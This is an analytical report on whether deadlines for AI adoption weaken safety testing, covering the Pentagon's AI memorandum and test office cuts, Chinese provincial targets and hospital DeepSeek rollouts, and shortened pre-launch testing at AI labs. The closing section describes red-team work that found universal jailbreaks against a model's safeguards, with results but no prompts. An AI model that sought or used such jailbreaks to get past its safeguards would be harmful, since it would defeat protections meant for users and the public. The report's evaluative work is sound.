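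The memorandum is good evidence that officials are allowed to skip checks and that their superiors want speed, but not that anyone skipped a check. A programme manager with permission to drop a test may still run it because the law requires it or because soldiers won't trust the system without it.

Even a full list of the board's waivers could understate how much testing was skipped. Hegseth told the AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memorandum. If the office deletes a testing rule, later programmes can leave out the test without asking the board for a waiver. As with NASA's criteria before the Challenger accident, only a comparison of the old and new guidance would reveal the change.

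### What the board cannot waive

Congress created an independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983, after M16 rifles had jammed in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York had failed its tests. The director reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary, and has to produce an unclassified version of any secret report. The law provides for field tests of weapons under realistic combat conditions. The Barrier Removal Board can't set aside any of these provisions.

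The protection has gaps, though. Programmes on the "middle tier" route, a simplified way of buying new equipment quickly, fall outside the testing office's explicit mandate. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such programmes. The office's staff told government auditors that the armed services could use the route to avoid tests the law would otherwise require. They could therefore skip a test without a waiver by buying the weapon this way. Another gap concerns general-purpose chatbots, which are not weapons.

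Some important safeguards are not statutes. Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The board's power seems to cover the directive because it is a policy. The law of armed conflict still applies to whoever uses the weapon.

Congress tried to add protection in its defence act for 2026. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act, many meant to speed up adoption and others requiring the department to write standards for AI. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that the act authorised a protected environment for testing, a team to evaluate AI across the department, and a committee to decide who is accountable for it. By August 2026 the deadlines for all three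 had passed and none existed.

### What followed

Kane and Chaudhry report that the department also missed its July date for the first demonstrations and had made no statement about the projects by 18 August. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety, but the department takes pride in its speed and would have had good reason to announce successful demonstrations. GenAI.mil is a partial exception, because staff had been using Google's Gemini on it since December 2025, a month before Hegseth set the date.

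Other chatbots took much longer to arrive. In December 2025 officials said that ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Gemini. According to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, they joined on 31 August 2026, after both had cleared the security level for sensitive unclassified data. Adding a supplier takes longer than updating a model already in place, so the delay did not directly breach the 30-day goal. It suggests that the department kept its security check despite the order to hurry. In a mid-2026 survey cited by Kane and Chaudhry, none of the department's decision-makers reported getting an authority to operate in under six months.

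A chatbot can pass these security checks and still give soldiers false information. The department also has more models to evaluate. In May 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of its Claude model, the department raised the number of suppliers authorised for its most secret networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry saw no matching increase in staff or equipment for evaluation, and say the department relies largely on the suppliers' own benchmarks.

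There is no public record of the board waiving a safety test. Since the board doesn't have to publish its decisions, this is only weak evidence that it left testing alone. Kane and Chaudhry credit the department with removing barriers that deserved to go, but do not name a test among them. The January dates pass the timing test at best, and nobody has yet produced a document or witness connecting them to a dropped check.

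### A smaller test office

The department's clearest loss of safety work came on 27 May 2025, when Hegseth ordered the operational test office to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end its contractor support within seven days. The office later regained some posts and had 45 in January 2026. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists nine of ten posts restored in cyber testing but only five of 19 in land warfare.

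The number of weapon programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year, after staying between 237 and 266 since 2021. Some left for harmless reasons, such as finishing testing or being cancelled. But the staff shrank faster than the list, so the office went from about two programmes for each civilian post to almost four.

Staff told GAO that they had to oversee more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields. They also lost access to test data for about two months when the contractor that managed it stopped work. They thought soldiers were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. The auditors did not confirm any such case, and one would be hard to find because the office had too few people to examine the weapons for faults.

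Outsiders also have less information. In August 2026 members of the Senate and House armed services committees complained to Hegseth that all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), also asked what analysis had justified the cuts, since the department had not provided any. The signatories strongly oppose the reorganisation, but anyone could check their claim about the website.

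No target date explains these cuts. Hegseth made them seven months before his AI memorandum, and although Replicator's deadline was approaching at the time, nothing links it to the cuts. He justified them by promising greater efficiency and savings of $300 million a year. In November 2025 he told the National War College, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". That is a general preference for speed, which would weaken testing even if the department abolished every target date. The cuts may still make the target dates set later more harmful, because a smaller office needs longer to review the same weapon.

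The unit responsible for the safe use of AI was also short of staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that it had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026. Its coordinating council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, according to auditors quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a set of tools for generative AI. The gap in meetings began before Hegseth took office and ended before he set his AI deadlines, so neither he nor the deadlines can have started it.

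### Assurance in the June memorandum

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a broader order on AI in defence and intelligence, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum makes "assurance" one of four aims, alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability. It requires agencies to use rigorous testing to ensure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

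Trump gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI and to change their purchasing so that they could bring in new models quickly. With the same deadline for both, agencies could be ready to buy faster before they had agreed how to test what they bought. He also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, and a plan for an AI test range if Congress pays for it.

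Experts disagree about how much this changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from caution first to speed first. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* presents more favourable assessments from two former officials. Vinh Nguyen, who was responsible for AI safeguards at the National Security Agency, thinks the order requires both speed and safety. Michael Horowitz, who worked on new technology at the Pentagon, sees more continuity with President Biden's policy than change, but doubts that the Trump administration will carry out the order.

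Kane and Chaudhry object that Trump put no office in charge of assurance and provided no money for it. The first objection is slightly too strong, because he did name the officials who must write the test methods. But he did not name an independent tester with the power to reject a system, or require agencies to finish their tests before using a model, although Nguyen reads the order as requiring this. Neither an order to test nor permission to skip a test is good evidence of what agencies did.

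### The case for moving faster

Armies that adopt useful technology late also lose lives. Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets in Ukraine from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army that waited a year to certify the software would need about five drones during that year to hit as many targets as one drone equipped with it. Ukraine has cut testing and approval of unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if a new system goes wrong, "we simply stop using it".

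Long testing does not guarantee a useful weapon either. The US Navy ordered an unmanned helicopter, the MQ-8C Fire Scout, in 2012 and flew it a year later. The Navy cleared it for operations after six more years of development and testing, then decided in 2024 to give up the fleet. By contrast, a small company won a contract for a cheap attack drone called LUCAS in the summer of 2025, and American forces were using it in combat less than a year later.

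Rushing development can also delay a system. The army's THAAD missile defence system began testing in 1995, three years after the contract, and failed repeatedly. Its manufacturer told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control were to blame. The first system entered service in 2008.

Many test rules fit software badly. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the department involve testers earlier and test repeatedly as a product changes. An authority to operate can take 12 to 18 months, while AI companies release new models every few months, so even a careful reviewer may approve a version that nobody uses any more. Kane and Chaudhry would let new models onto networks provisionally and monitor their security continuously. They would separately test whether a model does what its supplier claims, and would not relax that test to meet any deadline. Hegseth put both the security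 check and the test of suppliers' claims in the same list.

His strongest argument is that use in the field is itself a test, with feedback "within days not years". This works well if failures do little harm and are easy to see, and somebody records them. A soldier can see that a drone has missed, but there may be no sign that a program has misidentified a building, especially after a missile has destroyed it.

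In a 2024 army evaluation, the department's Maven system, which finds objects in images, identified objects correctly 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used Maven together with Claude to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven may have improved a great deal since 2024, but the department has published no newer accuracy figures. Such heavy use tests the system only if analysts go back and check its results.

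Testing before use also has limits. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries, operating largely automatically, shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three crew members. Patriot had been tested for decades, though Kane and Chaudhry mention the case as a warning against hurried AI. War can expose faults that testing misses, so the department needs evidence from both.

Testing can also speed up adoption, because a commander has to be willing to switch the system on. A defence official told Steckler that during the US Navy's fighting with the Houthis in 2024, one warship's captain postponed an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat.

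## Surveys of AI adoption in Chinese hospitals and local government

Chinese hospitals and local governments often advertise that they have adopted AI, whereas armed forces conceal most of what they do with it. Researchers have counted hundreds of these adopters since early 2025, and one team checked whether leading hospitals mentioned any testing. China also has national targets for AI use with set dates, so it seems a good place to study whether such targets weaken testing. That depends first on whether the targets affect hospital directors and county officials at all.

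### How a national target reaches a local official

Since China gave up central planning, its economic targets have been guidelines that provinces don't have to copy, but officials still spend months settling their own versions. The most studied is the target for GDP growth. SCCEI's *How China's GDP Targets Shape Its Economy* describes how the central government announces a national target each March. Provinces typically set higher targets than the national one, and cities often set higher targets than their province, a pattern called target amplification.

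Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Target Setting in Tournaments*, attribute amplification to contests for promotion. In their model, officials of the same rank compete for one promotion. Each official's score depends on y, the growth he achieves, and ȳ, the target his superior has set. His chance of promotion is his score divided by the total of all the competitors' scores.

Suppose the score is y − ȳ, the amount by which growth exceeds the target, and two mayors achieve growth of 10% and 9%. If the target is 5%, their scores are 5 and 4, and the first mayor has a 56% chance of promotion. If the target is 8%, the scores are 2 and 1, and his chance rises to 67%. A higher target makes each extra point of growth raise the chance of promotion by more, so it motivates officials even if nobody punishes them for missing it.

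If a superior sets the target too high, officials will decide the prize isn't worth the work and stop trying. Officials with fewer rivals will accept a higher target because they have a better chance of winning. The number of rivals falls at each lower level of the hierarchy. There are 31 provincial leaders, while on average a province has 10 or 11 cities and a city has eight or nine counties. The model therefore predicts higher targets at each lower level.

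The number of rivals may explain only a small part of the real gap. With the simple score above, the superior's best target is y(k + 1)/2k, where k is the number of competitors. At 10% growth, this is 5.2% for 31 provinces and 5.5% for ten cities, a difference of about a third of a percentage point. In the five-year plans from 1996 to 2010, provincial targets were on average at least two points higher than the national one. A different scoring rule could produce a larger gap.

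In each five-year plan that began between 1986 and 2016, at least 74% of provinces set a higher growth target than the central government, and in some plans all of them did. Cities generally set targets two or three percentage points above their province's.

The tendency of provinces to set growth targets above the national one also changed with the leadership's priorities. After Deng Xiaoping toured southern China in 1992 to promote market reforms, the central government raised its growth target from 6% to 8.5%, and the provinces raised theirs from an average of 6.8% to 10.4%. In 2014 Xi Jinping said that growth would matter less in judging local leaders. The share of provinces with a target above the national one fell from 100% in 2012 to 84% in 2016. Provincial leaders may also set high targets to show loyalty, though Li and colleagues found that some of their data did not fit this explanation.

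Chang, Wang and Xiong (2025) found in *Taming Cycles* that regions short of their growth target built more infrastructure, sold more land and borrowed more. Overly optimistic targets added debt equal to 14% of GDP from 2011 to 2019. Officials may also adjust the figures. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2018) found in *GDP Management to Meet or Beat Growth Targets* that prefectures, the level below provinces, reported just meeting a target about five times as often as just missing one. As with the ceilings on accidental deaths, such a cluster can also reflect a real last-minute effort. The economist Kefan Chen found that companies increase production around the point where their local government meets its growth target.

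These studies make it plausible that a national AI target would influence local officials. But they are about growth, which officials have long known affects their promotion, and none of them covered safety tests.

### Provincial targets for AI

Several provinces have published their own versions of the national AI Plus targets, which are 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

The province-level city of Chongqing set the highest targets. In its AI Plus action plan (2025), the city government aims to pass 70% by 2026, a year before the national date, and 80% by 2027. Its AI development plan for 2026 to 2030 keeps the national figure for 2030. Hunan Provincial People's Government's *The Implementation Plan for Implementing the State Council's "Artificial Intelligence+" Action* (2025) raises the 2027 figure to 75%. Zhejiang also chose 75%, but only for key industries, according to China Daily's *Zhejiang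 to expand real-world uses of new technologies* (2026). Jiangsu and Fujian kept the national figure for 2027, according to Jiangsu's *Jiangsu releases AI plus Action Roadmap* (2026) and GMT8 Press' *Fujian* (2025).

| Government | By 2026 | By 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | – | Over 70% | Over 90% |
| Chongqing | Over 70% | Over 80% | Over 90% |
| Hunan | – | Over 75% | Over 90% |
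| Zhejiang | – | Over 75%, key industries only | – |
| Jiangsu | – | Over 70% | – |
| Fujian | – | Over 70% | Over 90% |

Amplification has therefore recurred for 2027, but unevenly. Chongqing's figure is 14% above the national one, within the 10% to 30% range that Li and colleagues found for provincial growth targets. Hunan's is only 7% above. The three provinces with a figure for 2030 all kept to 90%, perhaps because a share can't exceed 100%. These five are a small and possibly unrepresentative selection from 31 provincial governments.

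The promotion model predicts that leaders set lower targets when many subordinates are competing, so it would not have predicted the targets in Chongqing, which has more than 30 districts and counties. A simpler explanation is that the city government wants Chongqing to be a national leader in applying AI, as its plan states.

Zhejiang's figures are hard to compare with the others because their scope is narrower. *Zhejiang to advance AI terminal industry* (Hangzhou municipal government, 2026) describes an earlier provincial plan to get AI terminals into over 70% of industrial firms with revenue of at least 20 million yuan. An inspector could count those firms, so it would be clear if officials missed the target.

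An earlier deadline affects testing more than a higher adoption target does, because it leaves less time to test. The central government gave the country about 28 months to reach 70%. Chongqing published its plan in mid-December 2025 and gave itself little more than a year to pass 80%. The headline goals of the city's two plans include a largely complete system of safety governance and regulation by 2030, three years after the adoption deadline. The city may have adequate rules well before then.

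The policy has also reached lower levels of government. In May 2026 the city of Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, issued its own AI Plus plan, which cites both the national policy and the regional government's version.

### DeepSeek in the leading hospitals

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that anyone could download, adapt and use commercially for free. For *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (2025), Jiang, Wang and colleagues searched the websites and official social media accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals for announcements about DeepSeek. By 28 June they had found 58 deployments in 48 of the hospitals. The first was on 10 February, and within a month there were 37, in 33 hospitals.

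Hospitals intended 60% of these systems to help with diagnosis and 40% to recommend treatment or medication, so an error could affect a patient's care. Hospitals clearly reported a pre-deployment assessment for 21 of the 58 systems (36%), gave results for 13 (22%) and identified risks for five (9%). No hospital explained how it had run its tests or which cases it had used.

The hospitals could not have relied on published research. The first study of DeepSeek's performance in health care appeared on 28 February, 18 days after the first deployment, and only one more followed before April. None of the 27 studies that Jiang and colleagues reviewed tested a system that any of these hospitals had deployed.

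Hospitals reported higher accuracy for DeepSeek than researchers did. For diagnosis, hospitals reported 90% to 100%, while studies that compared its answers with known diagnoses found 62% to 89%. For treatment, hospitals reported 85% to 95%, and the studies found 64% to 87%. Hospitals may have adapted the model to their own work or tested it on easier cases. The studies aren't very reliable either, since half of them used 21 cases or fewer. If a model gets 19 of 21 cases right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 70% to 99%. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 review of research on DeepSeek in medicine, which covers studies up to November 2025, also found that the model's performance varied between specialties and that it sometimes invented information.

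Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that some hospitals may have run tests without mentioning them, but they believe most deployed DeepSeek without a comprehensive assessment because they had so little time. The dates support this view. Every hospital that named its version used R1, which became available on 20 January, according to *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare*. The 37 early systems were therefore announced within seven weeks of R1's release. In that time, a hospital could check a few hundred past cases, but it could not follow patients long enough to learn whether the system had improved their treatment.

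A hospital that ran no test may not have skipped a required step, because it is unclear which rule, if any, required testing. China regulates AI medical devices and has had rules for generative AI since 2023, but Jiang and colleagues say the 2023 rules mainly cover the companies that supply the technology and place few direct duties on hospitals. On 29 March, according to *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI*, two professional bodies released an expert consensus on how hospitals should deploy DeepSeek. By then, most of the deployments that Jiang and colleagues counted had happened.

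In a 2025 commentary in the medical journal *JAMA*, Wong Tien Yin of Tsinghua University and his co-authors called Chinese hospitals' adoption of DeepSeek "too fast, too soon". The Star's *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’* reports their concern that some doctors would rely too heavily on plausible but false answers, while more careful colleagues would have to check the output under time pressure. Many hospitals ran the model on their own computers to protect patients' data, but this made them responsible for security, which they were often poorly equipped to provide. Wong later told Rachel Cheung of The Wire China that nobody had clearly defined how to train, evaluate and test an AI model in a hospital.

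Hurried adoption of AI is easier to defend where patients would otherwise get poor care. Cheung cites research in which as few as one in five village clinicians correctly diagnosed unstable angina, a dangerous heart condition. In another study, Baidu's chatbot diagnosed angina and asthma with 77% accuracy, compared with 25% for doctors in the small city of Luohe, but it also ordered unnecessary tests and prescribed unsuitable drugs at alarming rates. An imperfect system might well help patients in such places. The argument is much weaker for the hospitals that Jiang and colleagues studied, which have some of the best doctors in China.

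### Why the hospitals hurried

The AI Plus targets of August 2025 came too late to have started the rush of deployments. Hospitals also do not appear to have been speeding up as August approached. Jiang and colleagues found 37 deployments in the first four weeks and 21 in the next sixteen, so the weekly rate fell by more than 80%, although half the hospitals had still announced none.

Earlier policies may have contributed to hospitals' adoption of DeepSeek. In 2024 the National Health Commission, China's health ministry, listed more than 80 possible uses for AI in health care, including acupuncture robots and chatbot therapy. Cheung writes that this list and later guidelines spurred the sector into action. However, her figure of more than 755 hospitals and clinics using DeepSeek dates from May 2025, before the guidelines, so of the two, only the list could have contributed to it. *DeepSeek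 Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025), a letter in a medical journal, also links the adoption of DeepSeek to older national policies to digitise hospitals.

Local officials had also been promoting AI for years. Jamestown Foundation's *‘AI +’ Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation* traces the phrase "AI plus" through local policies from 2019, including a Beijing plan in early 2020 to develop "AI plus health". The central government used the phrase in its annual work reports for 2024 and 2025. A hospital director could therefore have known in February that officials would welcome an AI announcement, even without a percentage target.

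The release of R1 can explain why hospitals moved in that particular month, because it gave them a capable model for free. These policies can't explain the timing. Hospitals still had to pay for computers and staff, but Cheung reports that AI companies typically offer well-known hospitals their services for free, so that they can advertise the connection to hospitals that will pay. These companies had a commercial reason to get a system announced quickly and little reason to help a hospital find faults in it.

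Jiang and colleagues add that social media pressured hospitals to adopt DeepSeek to avoid looking technologically backward. This resembles the race experiment in which participants who had fallen behind took more risks. It also suggests that an AI race can form among public hospitals that are not trying to sell anything.

A free model and the fear of seeming behind probably started the rush, and official enthusiasm probably encouraged public hospitals to join it. A national target date was at most a distant influence, since China had been working towards its 2030 leadership goal since 2017 without a comparable rush. The hospital evidence is therefore useful mainly as a warning that if auditors find an untested AI system in a Chinese hospital in 2027, the hospital may have adopted it before the 70% target existed.

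### Announcements ahead of use

Some adoption was less extensive than it sounded. In ChinAI's *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines a claim that 72 provincial and city governments had "fully deployed" DeepSeek by early March 2025. He explains, based on reporting by Erica Zhao of the Chinese technology site Leiphone, that governments and state-owned companies often bought a single machine with the model already installed.

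Only one leading supplier told Zhao it had made a repeat sale, of two machines to a research institute. Another supplier's salesman said enquiries had fallen since April from hundreds a day to little more than ten. Ding writes that early buyers mostly wanted to be able to say they had adopted DeepSeek, and paid little attention to which version they needed or what software would run on it. Suppliers who gave demonstrations at hospitals often found that managers had no questions.

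Zhao relied heavily on salespeople, who may prefer to blame poor sales on careless customers, and her account covers only one way of buying the technology. But it is consistent with a later survey of 571 medical staff at 102 institutions across China, which Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) report in *Application, Educational Value, and Ethical Concerns of DeepSeek in Healthcare*. About 43% said that their institution had deployed DeepSeek, but 80% of all respondents had never used it to write clinical records, one of the uses that hospitals announced most often. Even if all the others worked at institutions that had deployed it, only about half of the respondents at those institutions would have used it this way.

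The survey's respondents came through academic networks and online platforms, so they were probably more interested in AI than most Chinese doctors, and real use may be lower still. But the survey's detailed questions were about record-keeping, and a doctor who never uses DeepSeek for notes may still ask it about a diagnosis.

Shallow adoption makes the missing tests less dangerous, because a system can't mislead doctors who don't use it. It also weakens the evidence that hospitals skipped tests before use. According to Zhao, suppliers commonly announced a finished system before adapting it to the customer's needs. Reliability tests, repairs and staff training could take months. Some hospitals that reported no assessment may therefore have announced a system that was not yet ready to test.

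The 36% in the study by Jiang and colleagues could also overstate serious testing, because a hospital that reports an assessment may have tried the system on a few easy cases. The figure is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of systems that received a serious test. It reliably measures only how many hospitals thought testing was worth mentioning, and evidently most did not.

### After the targets

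Three days after China published the AI Plus targets, its planning agency warned provinces not to overdo their response. *China doubles down on AI* (Nurmamat, 2025) reports that Zhang Kailin, an official at the agency, told reporters that regions should be "firmly avoiding disorderly competition and blind expansion". At the same news conference, the agency promised more vouchers to help companies pay for computing power and said it was trying out subsidies for consumers who buy AI products.

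The warning was mainly about wasteful investment, since Beijing feared that every region would build the same industry. It set no minimum standard for testing. Local officials therefore had a numerical target for adoption but only general advice about caution, and Holmström and Milgrom's model suggests that the target would get more attention. Hunan set a target above the national figure two months after the warning, and Chongqing did so in December.

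The health authorities have also set dates that apply more directly to doctors. Cheung reports that they aim to establish pilot zones for experimental medical AI by 2027 and to have AI diagnostic tools throughout primary care by 2030. An inspector can easily check whether a village clinic has a diagnostic tool, so the 2030 goal could put more pressure on health officials than a national penetration rate does. The pilot zones could reveal faults before the tools reach every clinic, if officials wait for the results.

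A single survey can't show whether the targets have changed how hospitals test AI. The study by Jiang and colleagues ended two months before the targets appeared, and Liu and colleagues did not compare hospitals before and after them. But the earlier study provides a baseline. Researchers could repeat its search for systems announced since August 2025 and see whether hospitals still report an assessment for about a third of them. They could then compare Chongqing and Hunan, which raised the target for 2027, with Jiangsu and Fujian, which did not. If hospitals began to report fewer tests only in Chongqing and Hunan, competition and free software would be unlikely explanations, because all four places have both.

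Such a comparison would need test records as well as announcements, since hospitals under pressure might start mentioning assessments without doing more testing. The adoption figures will need similar caution. Chongqing's 70% target is due at the end of 2026, and if its districts report rates clustered just above that figure, it would be worth checking how they counted, given the experience with growth targets.

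## Company documents and insider accounts from AI laboratories

Chinese hospitals adopted a model that DeepSeek had already released. The company that trains a model should test it for dangerous abilities before releasing it. A national target date could weaken that testing if companies use the date to argue for lighter rules, if a government pays them to meet it, or if they release a model sooner because of it.

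### China's 2030 goal in OpenAI's lobbying

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for American AI policy. In the covering letter, Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Later in the letter he wrote, more mildly, that the party wants China to be "the global leader by 2030". In a second submission that October, Lehane (2025) again wrote that China aimed to overtake the United States by 2030.

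The 2030 goal in China's 2017 plan includes making China "the world's primary AI innovation center", in DigiChina's translation. It does not mention the United States, but "overtake" is a fair inference from the translation, because a country can't become the primary centre without passing whichever country holds that position now. However, the Chinese adjective, *zhuyao*, can also mean "major", and Chinese has no word for "the", so the State Council may have promised only that China would be one of the main centres. Lehane's milder version is closer to the text.

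OpenAI asked for a great deal in the two submissions:

| Subject | March 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Exemption from state rules on the security of advanced models, for companies in a voluntary federal partnership | Similar protection for companies that work with the federal AI testing centre |
| Government security approval | A faster route, possibly with temporary waivers | More use of the new civilian fast route, and a similar one for defence |
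| Energy and construction | Faster permits, including exemptions from environmental review | 100 gigawatts of new power capacity a year |
| Copyright | Freedom to train models on copyrighted work | – |
| Safety testing | Test facilities on secure government premises | Fewer legal barriers to testing, and more staff for the federal centre |

Some of these requests would help safety work, and a company trying to avoid testing would have little use for them. In October, Lehane asked for general permission to share sensitive chemical and biological information with vetted staff who test models, so that companies would not need an export licence each time. He also asked for legal immunity for approved tests of whether a model would produce child abuse material.

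The request that comes closest to relaxing a security check concerns FedRAMP, the programme that assesses online services before US agencies use them. Lehane wrote that approval took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for commercial customers. He suggested letting agencies experiment with new AI tools on real data, perhaps under a temporary waiver, which would give them access about a year earlier. Suppliers would still have to monitor their systems, and agencies would make their usual checks before deploying a tool. By October the government had introduced a faster process, which Lehane praised.

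Lobbying of this kind is more likely to weaken the government's checks on a company than to weaken the company's tests of its own models. It is also hard to know whether the 2030 date persuaded anyone, because the administration already disliked regulation and OpenAI had commercial reasons for nearly all its requests. Lehane counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures, and complying with 50 sets of rules would be expensive even if China had no AI plan.

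In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic relied on a forecast that extremely capable AI could arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. It asked the government to build up its ability to test models for national security risks and to add 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027. Anthropic used a date earlier than 2030 to argue for more testing, so urgency does not necessarily lead a company to ask for less. Google, like OpenAI, wanted federal law to override state rules on advanced models.

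None of these letters is evidence about what a company's testers did, but they could still do some harm by increasing enmity in the race model's sense.

### State contests and contracts

South Korea has tied public money for AI developers to a timetable. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to build large AI models that would not depend on foreign ones, and supported the teams with computing power and data. It planned to eliminate teams about every six months until two remained. The first elimination was in January 2026, so the teams had roughly five months to produce something the judges could compare.

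Shortly before that decision, critics accused several teams of reusing Chinese work. Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company, had taken its image-processing component from Alibaba's Qwen models. Teams and critics disagreed about how much reuse the rules allowed. The ministry eliminated Naver Cloud for insufficient independence, although its overall score was high enough to continue. It also eliminated another team, NC AI, because its score was too low.

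Borrowing a component saves time, so one would expect it from a team with five months. But the dispute is about originality, not skipped checks, and a widely used component may have fewer undiscovered faults than a new one.

It is also hard to tell from the contest whether deadlines or competition affected safety testing. A team that dropped a safety test in December could have done so to be ready for January or to beat the other four teams. The science ministry could make the contest more informative by publishing, at each elimination, which safety tests each team had planned and which it had completed.

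Contracts can also impose deadlines. The Pentagon aims to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release, which gives a company no reason to shorten its tests before release. Custom models are a greater concern. In March 2025, Lehane asked the government to pay for models trained on classified data, even though such models might have no commercial market. A laboratory building one would have a single customer and a single delivery date, much like the publishers of South Korea's AI textbooks. If that customer also judged whether the model was safe, nobody else would be able to notice a missing test.

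### Days instead of months

The best-known account of shortened testing at an AI company is a *Financial Times* report from April 2025. According to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), the newspaper found that OpenAI had cut the time allowed for safety tests from months to days. Its sources were eight people, some of them OpenAI staff and others outside testers. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* gives the testing time as six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and less than a week for some new models. One tester called the change "reckless". *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources.

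These articles all summarise the same report, so they amount to one piece of evidence. They agree that the cause was competition. City AM names Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals OpenAI wanted to stay ahead of, while TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) puts more emphasis on DeepSeek.

China's 2030 goal can't by itself explain why OpenAI shortened its testing. The goal dates from 2017 and was the same when OpenAI gave GPT-4 six months of testing as when it gave later models a few days. The goal might have affected OpenAI indirectly if it made DeepSeek, which Lehane describes as subsidised and controlled by the Chinese state, work faster. But OpenAI's American rivals were not working to a Chinese target, and they would have put pressure on its schedule even without DeepSeek.

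It is less clear that OpenAI broke its own rules. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tests models for dangerous abilities, is built around levels of ability and does not promise testers a fixed number of weeks. OpenAI revised the policy in the same month as the newspaper's report. The new version lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This clause permits OpenAI to weaken a check but does not show that it has done so. It does link weaker checks to a rival's launch in writing, and investigators rarely find such a link for a government's deadline.

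Figures for later models come from testers and from system cards, in which companies report how they tested a model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects many of these figures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, appears most often in the table below. Apollo Research and METR are independent research groups.

| Model | Public launch | Outside testers | Time before launch |
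|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Four weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | AISI | Eight days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | AISI | Three working days |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | Four private testing firms | About five weeks |

The figure for GPT-5 comes from METR's report, and the one for GPT-5.6 from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The table shows no steady trend, and the testers had different tasks. For example, METR measured what GPT-5 could do, while the four firms tried to break through GPT-5.6's safeguards. The companies also test their own models, often for longer, so a short period of outside testing doesn't mean that a model was tested for only a few days.

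Three working days is still very little for a government institute, and even eight days can leave no time to act on the results. AISI began testing Opus 4.5 on a Thursday, and Anthropic launched the model eleven days later, on a Monday. If the institute finished on the eighth day, Anthropic had one working day left before the launch. It could have used the system card to describe a serious fault, but it could hardly have retrained the model unless the institute had reported the fault earlier.

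Anthropic described the arrangements for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround", but those phrases don't explain why the schedule was so tight. Anthropic chose its own launch dates, so the immediate cause of the short test was its own launch date rather than a government deadline. A rival's expected launch may have influenced that choice, but this is a guess, with no document or witness to support it.

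Some testers can also do less than their days of access suggest. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reported that outside testers still sometimes had days instead of weeks. They often shared one connection to the model and soon reached its usage limits, and large tests had become very expensive to run. A team that reaches those limits may spend much of its week waiting.

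### Whether automation makes up the difference

OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. This is a reasonable defence. An automated system would have to work 26 times as fast as people to find in one week as many faults as they find in six months, which is easily possible for faults it is programmed to look for.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards that work for many different forbidden requests. The search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, of computing on a single A100 chip. With the best jailbreak it found, the model completed 10% of a set of hacking tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the model completed none with the same jailbreak. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argues that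 automation covers far more types of attack than people could and shortens the time between finding a weakness and fixing it.

But people still found flaws that the machines had missed. AISI discovered universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it was told about before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find more like them. OpenAI argues that a serious attack takes many steps, that other safeguards would interrupt some of them, and that people who protect computer systems need the model too.

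More time for testing would not have changed much. OpenAI already knew that skilled testers could get past its safeguards, and another month would mainly have given it more examples. AISI had enough time to find a serious weakness but no power to stop the launch.

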